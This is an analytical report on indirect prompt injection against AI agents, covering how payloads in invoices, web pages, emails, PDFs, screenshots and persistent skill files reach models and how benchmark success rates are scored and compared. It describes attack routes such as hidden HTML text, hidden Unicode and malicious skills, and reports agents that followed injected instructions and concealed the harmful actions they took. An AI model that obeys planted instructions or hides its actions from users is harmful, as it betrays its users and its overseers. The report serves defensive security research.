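# Why Prompt Injection Succeeds More Often in Some Input Formats Than in Others

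## What agents read and how attacks on them are scored

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside content and takes actions through software tools. It may open a user's email, look up a record in an accounting system, browse a web page or send a payment. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text or an image, called the payload, in a web page, email or document that the agent reads while doing a task for its user. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) distinguishes this from direct injection, in which the attacker is the user and types into the interface. Published tests report very different success rates for payloads in different kinds of object, so an agent can look safe with one kind and vulnerable with another. Explaining such a gap requires knowing what the model received from each object and what the test counted as a success.

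### How outside content enters an agent

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that an agent runs. The agent keeps a context, which holds everything relevant to the task so far. The context starts with the system prompt, where the developer describes the tools and sets the rules, and the user's request is added next. The agent sends the context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request for this week's invoices. If the model returns a tool call, the agent runs the tool, appends the response to the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. It repeats this until the model returns a final answer. Outside content from tools therefore ends up in the same input as the developer's rules and the user's request.

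No mechanism inside a language model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by contrast with databases. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker types a database command into a form field meant for data. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of the input is the command, so the database never executes the rest. A language model has no equivalent because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers can tag outside content, train the model to give it less authority, or screen it for suspicious passages, but David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

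Whether a payload is an attack depends on what the user asked for and where the payload came from, as well as on its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence asking for the completed report to be sent to a certain address. That sentence is material to summarise if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Similarly, the same request for confidential details may be ordinary from a colleague and hostile from a stranger.

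Choi and colleagues divide indirect prompt injection by what the model mistakes the payload for. In instruction injection, the model treats outside data as a command and does the attacker's task. In data injection, the model treats attacker-written data as trusted data, such as a sender's name, and goes on with the user's task on false information. Write I for the instructions, T for data that the tool or agent generates itself, U for data that an outsider can write, and A for the payload, which always sits inside U. The attacks succeed when the following hold, with ≈ meaning that the model produces almost the same output:

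- Instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)
- Data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

A defence that stops A from passing as part of I may do nothing about A passing as part of T.

### One invoice in five formats

Suppose a user asks an agent to check a supplier's invoice and schedule the payment. The invoice has a number, an amount, bank details and a free-text note. An attacker controls the note and puts a payload in it, an instruction to forward the invoice to an outside address.

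The customer's accounting system stores the invoice as a structured record. A tool returns it as JSON, a text notation that places each value beside its field name. Braces, colons and quotation marks serve as delimiters, which mark where fields and objects begin and end. The JSON omits the logo, the page layout and anything else that has no field. The software has added the field names, and it may also have put a backslash before each quotation mark in the note so that a parser does not read it as the end of the field. The record contains both trusted and untrusted values. The accounting system generated the record's ID, the supplier wrote the note, and the model receives both as text.

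The supplier may also display the invoice on a web page, and here developers have the most conversions to choose from. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, compared four:

- plain text, which they produced by stripping the tags from the page's HTML;
- the HTML itself, with its tags, attributes, scripts and comments;
- the raw response, which includes the headers that a server sends along with a page;
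- a snapshot of the page after a browser has rendered it.

A payload in a header reaches the model only through the raw response. Converting a page can remove text, but it can also expose hidden text. If the page's styling hides a note from human readers, stripping the tags can remove the markup that hid it and leave an ordinary sentence. Stripped text also follows the order of the HTML source, which may differ from the order on the screen.

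Browser agents often work from an accessibility tree, the outline of headings, buttons and text that browsers maintain for screen readers. *Snapshots*, a documentation page for the widely used browser-automation tool Playwright, describes how the software prints this outline for a model and gives every element a short reference that the agent uses to click or type. The caller can limit the depth of the tree or ask for a single branch, and either choice can leave out an injected note deep in the page. Simpler fetching tools can miss content for other reasons. The one described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* retrieves a page's text but does not support sites that JavaScript assembles in the browser. Developers can also cap the length of what it returns, and Anthropic notes that the tool truncates longer text, so a payload at the bottom of a long page may never reach the agent.

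If the supplier emails the invoice, a mail tool may handle the message much as the accounting tool handled the record. In Choi and colleagues' example, the tool returns a JSON object with an ID, a sender, a subject and a body. The mail service generates the ID and sender, and whoever wrote the message controls the subject and body. Many emails carry both a plain-text and an HTML version of the body, and the software has to pick one. It processes an attached invoice according to its file type.

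A PDF can reach a model in at least two ways. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, Anthropic's system converts each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Anthropic's models, one interface does this only if the developer switches on citations; otherwise the model receives only the extracted text. A three-page PDF takes up about 7,000 tokens with page images and about 1,000 without them. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes a similar combination of text and page images for PDFs, but only text for Word files. For spreadsheets, OpenAI's software reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model.

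Extracting a PDF's text and converting its pages to images can each change the note. Text extraction discards the layout, so on a two-column invoice it may mix line items from the left with totals from the right. The page image keeps the columns, but its resolution may change. Google's *Document understanding* states that its software shrinks large pages to at most 3,072 by 3,072 pixels and enlarges small ones to 768 by 768. Small print can therefore become unreadable in the image while remaining clear in the extracted text.

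A screenshot contains only what the browser drew. It omits comments, headers and metadata, as well as anything below the bottom of the window unless the software captures the full page. The software adds no field names or element references. If a box separates the note from the bank details, the model has to recognise both the words and the box from the pixels.

Whether a person can notice a payload doesn't determine whether the model receives it. Chang and colleagues define a payload as visible or hidden relative to a particular view of the content. For example, an instruction in an HTML comment is hidden from someone viewing the page in a browser but not from an agent that receives the HTML.

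### Format, representation and modality

These conversions make "format" too loose a word for comparing results. Here, the format is the kind of object the agent is given (a structured record, web page, email, PDF or screenshot). The representation is what the model receives after software converts that object. The modality is the channel through which the content enters the model, such as text or image. An input path consists of a format, the software that converts it and the resulting representation.

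| Format | What the software does | Representation | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured record | Returns fields and values | JSON | Text |
| Email | Copies sender, subject and body into fields | JSON | Text |
| Web page | Strips the tags | Plain text | Text |
| Web page | Lists the elements and adds references | Accessibility tree | Text |
| PDF | Extracts the text | Plain text | Text |
| PDF | Extracts the text and draws each page | Plain text with page images | Text and image |
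| Screenshot | Captures the rendered page | Image | Image |

An email and an accounting record can reach the model in the same notation, while PDFs in two different tests may reach it in different representations and modalities. A success rate "for PDFs" is therefore unclear unless we know how the PDFs reached the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for web pages in *BrowseSafe++*: converting a page may remove or alter the payload, which confounds comparisons between agents that use different representations.

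Test designers can also skip the conversion. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, a Tencent Zhuque Lab study of an open-source agent framework, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran every case in two versions. In one, they gave the agent text imitating, say, a calendar entry or a spreadsheet. In the other, they built the content in its actual format and extracted what the model would receive. Only the second version tests the effects of parsing, metadata and encoding in a real file.

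### What a success rate counts

Attacks are usually scored by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet the test's criterion for success. *ContextLure* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it satisfies the benchmark's condition for the malicious goal.

The condition for success varies a good deal between tests, so an ASR can measure how often an agent does anything from printing a word to moving money. *Divide and Inject* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, and it counts a success only if the agent performed the right action on relevant content and directed it at the right target. Ying and colleagues required a sensitive action, such as sending an email, for 32 of their 35 attack objectives, and their rule-based judge also checked details such as the recipient. For the other three, the agent only had to output a particular string.

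Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly when it is not under attack. *DefenseComposer* (2026) computes it over separate runs without an attack. Benign utility should be reported with the ASR because an agent that cannot read a format is also hard to attack through it. If long HTML pages make the agent fail before it answers, its ASR on those pages will be close to zero. Readers can then tell from its low benign utility that the agent failed to process the pages rather than resisted the attack. Utility under attack, which *ContextLure* also reports, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while a payload is present.

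### Three stages of success

A single ASR hides where attacks fail. For a payload to succeed, three things have to happen in order:

1. The payload reaches the model.
2. It influences the model, whose plan or output moves toward what the attacker wants.
3. The agent completes the attacker's action.

Ying and colleagues similarly check whether the planted content reached the model, whether the plan changed, whether a sensitive action followed, and whether its details matched the attacker's objective. They separately label runs in which the content reached the model but their rule-based judge found neither full nor partial compliance. *MUZZLE* (2026), which tests web agents, records a partial outcome when the agent adopts the attacker's objective but does not finish it. After a failed attack, its judge checks whether the payload was in the agent's context and the agent ignored it. The gap between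 the later stages can be large. In *ANGLER* (2026), another test of web agents, the agents engaged with 52.4% of malicious pop-ups, but only 17.1% of those attacks reached their goal.

The stages combine by multiplication, provided that each rate uses only the cases that passed the stage before:

ASR = (share that arrive) × (share of arrivals that influence the model) × (share of those that the agent completes)

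*Hidden in Memory* (2026) calculates the success of attacks that plant false memories by multiplying the rates at which the agent stores a memory, retrieves it and uses it.

In an invented example, a tester sends 100 attacks through each of two formats.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 100 | 100 |
| Payloads that reach the model | 80 | 20 |
| Payloads that influence the model | 20 | 10 |
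| Attacks completed | 5 | 5 |
| Influence, as a share of arrivals | 25% | 50% |
| Completion, as a share of influenced cases | 25% | 50% |
| ASR | 5% | 5% |

The bottom row shows the same ASR for both formats, but the model was influenced by 25% of the payloads it received in A and 50% in B. B's ASR is low because its converter loses four payloads in five. If a software update fixed the converter so that 80 payloads arrived, and the later rates stayed the same, the agent would complete 20 attacks. B's ASR would then rise to 20% with no change in the model.

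The design of a test can have the same effect. *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent runs and replayed each on the target model from the point where the payload appears, so the payload always reaches the model. In such a test, formats A and B would score 6.25% and 25%, and B would look four times as dangerous as A.

These stage rates need careful interpretation. The 20 payloads that get through in B may be unlike the 80 that get through in A. For instance, if the converter cuts long text, only short payloads get through, and these may be more or less persuasive than long ones. Arrival is also harder to define for images, since the pixels of the note can reach the model at a resolution too low for it to read the words. Influence is the hardest of the three to observe, because the tester has to infer it from the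 agent's plan, output and tool calls. Chang and colleagues describe a payload containing an instruction to act only if the user requests payment of the invoice. If the tester requests only a summary, the test will record a failure, although the payload might have worked in the next exchange.

### Explanations to test

A difference in ASR between two formats has five main possible causes, each of which leads to different predictions. One is that conversion loses the payload in one format or exposes it in another. If so, the formats differ in the share of payloads that reach the model, and the gap in ASR should close once the tester counts only payloads that arrived intact.

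The structure of the data could matter even when the words are the same. Field names and tags may help the model recognise that an outsider wrote the note. They also give an attacker boundaries to imitate, which is how data injection works, so structure might make data injection succeed more often while making the other kind of attack succeed less often.

If modality is the cause, the same legible payload should still succeed at different rates as text and as an image when everything else is equal. The effect of training is harder to isolate. A model trained against attacks in emails and web pages may resist those but follow the same request in a page image. If training is the cause, the gap should vary between models depending on what each was trained on.

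The remaining possibility is that differences between the tests, rather than the formats, explain the entire gap in ASR. The test with the higher ASR may have used easier attack objectives, a more persistent attacker, a weaker model or a looser criterion for success.

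## How much attack success differs between formats in published tests

Published attack success rates for indirect prompt injection range from 0% to 100%. Testers usually group them by surface, the setting in which the agent works, such as a web browser, a code repository or a whole desktop. One surface can involve several formats, since a browser agent may read a page's HTML, its accessibility tree or a screenshot. Tests on different surfaces also often use different attackers, numbers of attempts and model generations, each of which can change the success rate severalfold.

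### Developers' figures by surface

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the capability and safety reports released with new models. Anthropic lists in one card red teaming by outsiders, a live bug bounty, and tests of coding, computer use and browser use. It groups all but the red teaming under adaptive attackers, who revise an attack based on how the model behaves. A computer-use agent sees screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard, while a coding agent reads and edits a software project's files.

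In these tests, attack success varies far more between models than between surfaces. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the success rates of single attack attempts in computer use. With extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts, the rates were 17.8% against Claude Opus 4.6, 12.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43% against Mythos Preview. Without extended thinking, they were 20.0%, 14.4% and 0.39%.

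With Anthropic's extra safeguards switched off, attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in one of 148 browser-use trials, or 0.68%. The rate for computer use was lower, at 0.43%, but the difference is very weak evidence that browsing is riskier. Even if the 148 trials were independent, one success would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.7%. No attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which took the figure from Anthropic's card. A model with a true rate of 2% would have no failures in 129 independent trials about 7% of the time.

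The coding tests give the attacker many more attempts. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, gives an ASR of 0.41%, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The meaning of these rates depends on how the attempts are counted. If 0.41% is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent and equally likely to work, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in 1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200, or about 56%, of scenarios. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far safer. Only a per-attempt rate could be compared with the single-attempt rate for computer use.

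On Gray Swan's test, which allows 15 attempts, The Decoder reports attack success rates of 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology in Fable. If that is also true of version 5, a gap as small as the 0.2 percentage points between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 can appear without any difference in the underlying model.

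TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates for indirect attacks from a 3 August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. The rates were 3.77% against the version called Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Indirect attacks can arrive in emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or tool responses, and these averages combine them, so they don't show how success differs between formats.

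Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI generated with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Its failure rate on indirect attacks is about 75 times as high, but this difference is between direct and indirect injection rather than between formats.

All of these models now have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows the model matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but Anthropic cautions that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. The older percentages may be badly out of date, so each new model's own card is a better starting point for assessing it. Progress has also been uneven, with Anthropic placing Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the earlier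 Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety.

### One competition, three kinds of agent

Attack success is easier to compare across surfaces when the same pool of attackers works on all of them under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of such a test, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. In this public competition on Gray Swan's platform, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

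The organisers built 41 scenarios, four of which they used in a trial round and left out of the final results. In 18 scenarios, an agent with tools received the payload in a field such as a message or a review. In 15, a coding agent found it in places such as a code comment or a configuration file. The other eight used screenshots, with the payload in a sidebar, an advertisement or another part of the page that an outsider might control. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with the payload in the last piece of content before the agent's turn. The competition therefore mostly measured whether payloads influenced agents and whether the agents completed the action, and did little to test whether converters lose text before it reaches the agent.

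Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents with tools, 3.13% on computer-use agents and 2.51% on coding agents, so the highest rate was less than twice the lowest. Rates varied more between models, with a 17-fold difference between Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

The order of the surfaces also varies by model. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% and 8.9%) in the figures from Dziemian and colleagues, although they call Opus 4.5 the only exception to the overall pattern. The computer-use average leaves out three of the 13 models because they can't read images, while the other two averages include all 13.

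There are other reasons to treat the ranking as rough. The 95% interval for tool use is narrow (4.68% to 4.96%) because there were so many attempts, but those attempts covered few scenarios. A different set of eight computer-use scenarios might have given quite a different average. Participants could also choose which scenarios and models to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. The most successful strategies differed between surfaces, and only one was in the top three for more than one surface. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, taken from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training.

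The choice of denominator affects the success rate even more. Participants in the competition could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided the 8,648 successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of about 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8%.

Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate per attempt, but attackers still broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues also selected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and replayed them unchanged on every model. Of these, 2.5% worked against Opus 4.5 and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The replay rates are higher than the competition rates because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

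An attack in the Arena usually counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked the final reply for signs of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second check, which gives the 8.5% ASR. Counting only the action would have nearly doubled the ASR.

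Participants also had more information than most attackers would. They could read the conversation up to the payload and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

Newer models have done better against at least some of these attacks. In the replay test, Gemini 3 Pro followed 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists later rounds of Gray Swan's Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

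### Five websites seen through screenshots

Attack success rates can differ widely even when every payload arrives as an image. For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) planted visible payloads in imitations of five web services and tested computer-use agents that worked from screenshots. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, attacks succeeded in 0.0% of runs on BBC News, 4.4% on Amazon, 12.2% on Booking.com, 44.9% in email and 51.3% on Messenger.

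The sites also differed in where the payload appeared. It was in a pop-up on Amazon, Booking.com and the BBC, but on the other two sites it was in an email or chat message that the user had asked the agent to handle. Cao and colleagues offer two explanations for the low BBC rate. First, the user wanted only a summary of the day's news, which required no private information or access to local files. Second, pop-ups are unusual on the BBC, so the model may have treated this one as less credible.

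In their most informative comparison, Cao and colleagues kept the email service the same and changed the user's task. The Gemini 2.5 Pro agent attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. They attribute the difference to how closely the malicious task resembled the user's. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send something elsewhere looks less out of place. The rates differed by 80 percentage points with no change of format, although they count attempts rather than completed attacks.

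Changing the agent software nearly reversed the order of the sites. Cao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 in both Anthropic's computer-use software and Browser Use, an open-source framework that gives the model a page's structure as well as its appearance.

| Site | Computer-use agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100.0% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC | 16.7% | 96.5% |
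| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |

Anthropic's software included a separate layer of defences that Browser Use lacked, and the two agents faced different test cases because many of the attacks required access to the computer's files. The results therefore don't establish that page structure makes pop-ups more dangerous. The Messenger rates also come from few cases, because only 7.5% of the benchmark's 306 cases used Messenger, and those were split between the two agents.

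Later models have much lower attack success rates on both kinds of surface, such as 0.43% for Mythos Preview in computer use and 0% for Opus 5 in browser use. Those figures come from other tests, so they don't show whether email and chat are still more dangerous than a pop-up on a news site.

### Ten file formats between sessions

The widest published comparison of file formats concerns files that an agent writes itself. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save a file in one session and read it in the next, without the earlier conversation. The agents used skills, packages of instructions, code and other resources for particular kinds of task. The attacker controlled one skill in each session. The first led the agent to write the payload into the file, and the second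 told the agent how to use it. This attacker had far more control than a supplier has over an agent that reads an invoice.

Liao and colleagues ran 270 cases on each of seven models. The attacker's intended harm occurred in 64.7% of the 1,890 runs, and in 50.2% of runs it occurred through the saved file as planned. This stricter rate ranged from 36.5% to 69.8% across ten formats. Among the three most common, it was 44.0% for Excel spreadsheets, 48.3% for SQLite databases and 54.0% for JSON.

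Liao and colleagues do not attribute these differences to format, because the formats also differed in their number of cases, business tasks and skills. Each business scenario produced nine cases, or 63 runs across seven models. The lowest and highest reported rates correspond exactly to 23 and 44 successes out of 63, so each may come from a single business scenario. If so, the 33-point gap could just as easily be due to the difference in tasks as to the difference in file types.

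The same runs also show large gaps when divided in other ways. Attacks that planted false facts succeeded through the file in 61.0% of runs, compared with 49.5% for those that planted instructions. The success rate was 59.0% when the first stage of the attack was hidden in a skill's code, compared with 44.4% when it was hidden in the written instructions.

### Which figures can be compared

The table below lists the main results. "Developer's own" means that the company that ran the test defined what counted as success. The last column gives the closest fair comparison for each row.

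| Test and input | ASR | Attack type | Success criterion | Attempts | Model date | Closest fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues: tool use | 4.82% | Adaptive, by people | Harmful action, usually concealed | About 272,000 over all three surfaces | 2025 | The other two surfaces, roughly |
| Dziemian and colleagues: computer use | 3.13% | Adaptive, by people | As above | As above | 2025 | As above |
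| Dziemian and colleagues: coding | 2.51% | Adaptive, by people | As above | As above | 2025 | As above |
| Cao and colleagues: Sonnet 3.5, screenshots of five sites | 0.0–51.3% | Static | Two of three model judges find the malicious task complete | Three runs per case | 2024 | Sonnet 3.7 on the same site |
| Liao and colleagues: ten file formats | 36.5–69.8% | Static, through two skills | Harm occurs through the saved file | One run per case and model | 2025–26 | Models on the same cases |
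| *Prompt Injection Robustness*: Mythos Preview, computer use | 0.43% | Adaptive | Developer's own | One | Before June 2026 | Opus 4.6, 17.8% |
| *Prompt Injection Robustness*: Mythos Preview, browser, safeguards off | 0.68% | Adaptive | Developer's own | One success in 148 | Before June 2026 | Computer use, very roughly |
| Digital Applied: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, coding | 0.41% | Adaptive | Developer's own | 200 per scenario | June 2026 | Opus 4.8, 2.09% |
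| The Decoder: Opus 5, browser | 0% | Adaptive | Developer's own | 129 scenarios | Mid-2026 | None close |
| The Decoder: Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | 2.0% | Indirect, mixed | Gray Swan's | 15 | Mid-2026 | Opus 4.8, 5.5% |
| TechRepublic: GPT-5.6 Sol, surfaces combined | 3.77% | Indirect, mixed | Developer's own | Average over test environments | Mid-2026 | Terra, 3.32%; Luna, 2.94% |

Most of the fair comparisons are between models on the same test, such as "Mythos Preview resisted these computer-use attacks far better than Opus 4.6". The Arena rows come closest to a fair comparison of surfaces because they share the same rules and pool of attackers, but each surface had its own scenarios and harmful actions.

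Comparisons between tests are much weaker because more than the format changes. Opus 5's 0% in a browser and Sonnet 3.5's 51.3% on Messenger come from different model generations, attackers, user tasks and judges. The coding figures of 2.51% in the Arena and 0.41% in Anthropic's card are also hard to compare. The Arena figure is an average over 13 models from 2025, and the Arena usually requires concealment for an attack to count as a success. Anthropic's figure is for one newer model facing an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. Data injection, for which Choi and colleagues give figures in JSON and web pages, needs a different success criterion because the agent may never leave the user's task.

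None of these rows gives a rate for PDFs alone, and none compares one payload across several formats with the same model and task. Ying and colleagues came closer to that comparison in their DeepSeek Harness study, which used paired versions of each case.

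## Separating the effect of the format from other differences

Suppose an agent forwards the supplier's invoice in 20% of attacks when the note arrives as JSON, and in 5% when it arrives in a PDF. The format may have caused the difference, but so may anything else that changed with it. In a matched comparison, the tester delivers the same attack to the same agent in both formats and keeps everything else fixed. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale, with tools returning results as free text, JSON and YAML (another text notation for fields and values) under otherwise identical settings.

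### How to run a matched comparison

1. Choose a set of attacks, each with its own user task, attack objective and payload, and build every attack in both formats. The invoice should have the same amount, bank details and note in each.
2. Within each pair, keep everything in the table below the same.
3. Run both versions without the payload. This gives the benign utility in each format and shows how often the agent takes the attacker's action unprompted.
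4. Run both versions with the payload, several times each if the agent's behaviour varies between runs.
5. Compare the two versions of each attack before averaging over attacks.

| Keep the same | How a difference could look like a format effect |
|---|---|
| Payload's meaning and style | The note is a plausible request in the email but a crude command in the PDF |
| Attack objective | The email attack only has to alter a summary, while the PDF attack has to send money |
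| User task | The user wants replies to emails but summaries of PDFs |
| Tools | The agent can send messages when it reads email but not when it reads PDFs |
| Placement | The note is the last field of the record but sits in the middle of the PDF |
| Timing | The agent reads the email first and may never open the attached PDF |
| Attacker budget | The attacker revises the email payload 50 times and the PDF payload never |
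| Judge | A program checks for a sent message in one format, and a model looks for signs of compliance in the other |
| Model and settings | The PDF test uses a newer model or has extra protections switched on |

This list is not complete. Chang and colleagues describe nine properties that distinguish attacks, including whether the system trusts the source, whether the payload tries to change the agent's memory, and whether it lets the user's task finish normally. A tester who collects emails from one benchmark and PDFs from another could easily vary several of these properties without noticing.

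Wording alone can change the success rate by more than most of the format gaps in published tests. Mou and colleagues wrapped attackers' requests in six ways, and the success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 1.18% to 59.14%. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than Gemini 3.1 Pro to one wrapper (59.14% against 32.56%) and less vulnerable to another (44.96% against 63.20%). Which of two formats is more vulnerable could also depend on the wording, since a wording that suits an email might look odd in a spreadsheet cell. It is safer to test each of several wordings in both formats.

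The number of attempts the attacker gets can matter even more. *IterInject* (2026) reports results for 248 attack cases against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attacker succeeded in 237 cases (96%) when it could revise its payload, 229 more than with the fixed starting payload. The starting payload therefore succeeded in only eight (about 3%). If a tester refines a payload in web pages and then copies it into PDFs, web pages will probably look more dangerous for that reason alone. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends adaptive tests of agents. In a matched comparison, an adaptive attacker needs the same number of attempts and the same feedback in each format.

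An attacker's earlier training can also affect how often it succeeds in each format. The *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution in comparing models on Gray Swan's test because the automated attacker trained against Claude models. Comparisons between formats would need the same caution if the attacker had trained mostly on web pages.

The runs without a payload show whether a model can process the format at all, so researchers don't mistake a model's failure to process it for resistance to the attack. When Khodayari and colleagues gave models web pages as HTML or raw responses, attacks often failed only because the model failed before producing usable output.

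Agents rarely take exactly the same steps twice, so it is hard to keep everything before the payload fixed. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes replaying a recorded run up to the payload, as in Gray Swan's test, and checking that the rebuilt prompt matches the original byte for byte before letting the agent continue. A tester could compare formats by replaying one run and changing only the tool response that contains the payload. A replay can't show whether the agent would have opened the file containing the payload.

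Testers can also vary two things at once if they run every combination. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does this for detectors, the programs that screen content for injections. It tests harmful-sounding and harmless-sounding instructions in two structures, as standalone prompts and inside a fixed set of host documents. Testers can compare the four combinations to see whether wording matters equally in both structures.

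Some differences come with the format, and whether to remove them depends on what the test is for. Suppose the accounting tool always puts the note in the last field, while PDF invoices have it halfway down the page. A company choosing between these two input paths should leave the note where it is, because that is where it will appear in real use. Someone trying to explain why the JSON version did worse should move the note and test again, since the cause could be its position rather than the notation.

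### DeepSeek Harness: the same attacks as text and as files

Ying and colleagues followed much of this procedure in their August 2026 test of DeepSeek Harness. They planted 35 attack objectives in 16 kinds of content, which they call channels. Each combination had the two versions described earlier, imitation text and content extracted from a real file, for a total of 16 × 2 × 35 = 1,120 cases.

They ran every case with 13 attack methods: a baseline that inserted the attacker's request unchanged, and 12 that reworded, disguised or split it. This made 35 × 13 = 455 runs for each version of each channel, and 14,560 in total. The table shows the ASR according to their rule-based judge, and its last column gives the difference as a number of runs.

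| Channel | Text | File | Change in successes, out of 455 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Unicode | 0.0% | 25.5% | +116 |
| Transaction record | 2.0% | 4.0% | +9 |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% | +8 |
| Skill | 14.3% | 16.0% | +8 |
| Spreadsheet | 3.5% | 5.3% | +8 |
| Markdown | 1.8% | 2.9% | +5 |
| Translation | 7.9% | 8.8% | +4 |
| Structured data | 4.0% | 4.2% | +1 |
| Code comment | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0 |
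| Email headers | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0 |
| Log file | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0 |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% | −3 |
| Configuration file | 4.6% | 2.4% | −10 |
| PDF metadata | 6.4% | 3.3% | −14 |
| Calendar event | 7.7% | 4.2% | −16 |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% | −37 |
| All channels | 5.1% | 6.2% | +79, out of 7,280 |

Injections succeeded slightly more often in files than in text, at 6.2% against 5.1%. Hidden Unicode accounts for the whole gap. In this channel, the payload uses characters that a computer stores but a screen does not display. It succeeded in 116 file runs and no text runs. Without this channel the order reverses, to about 4.9% for files and 5.4% for text. If we also leave out chat messages, files and text tie, with 327 successes in 6,370 runs each. Whether files or text have the higher success rate therefore depends on which channels the tester includes.

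The hidden Unicode injections probably failed because the model never received a readable payload in the text version, rather than because it received one and did not follow it. They had no successes in 455 runs, while even the weakest of the other channels had a few. Confirming this explanation would require checking what the model received in each version.

For web pages, the change from 5.1% to 4.4% is a difference of three runs, which could easily disappear if someone repeated the test. Successes for chat messages fell from 43 to six, which is much harder to attribute to chance, even though the 455 runs reuse the same 35 objectives and so aren't independent. The drop may have occurred because the file version surrounded the message with details that marked it as someone else's words, or because extraction damaged the payload. Stage rates for this channel would help distinguish between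 these explanations.

Comparing totals can also miss changes that cancel out. Web pages had 23 successes as text and 20 as files. The same 20 attacks may have worked in both versions, with three more working only as text. The totals would be the same if 23 attacks had worked only as text and 20 others only as files, but then the outcome would have differed in 43 pairs. Counting the attacks that worked only as text and those that worked only as files would show which happened. Some pairs will differ by chance, so running the same version twice helps show how often the outcome changes anyway. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) announces the release of the anonymised data, which should make it possible to count the pairs that differ.

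Comparisons between channels are much less controlled than comparisons within one, because the user's task can differ as well. In one run that Tencent Zhuque Lab describes, the user wanted a summary of quarterly updates on a web page. In another, the task was to load a skill for summarising PDFs. Agents are supposed to follow the instructions in a skill, so the high rates for skills may have more to do with that role than with any file type. Some of the channels are also not formats in the sense used here. "PDF metadata" excludes the words on the page, and hidden Unicode can conceal text in many formats.

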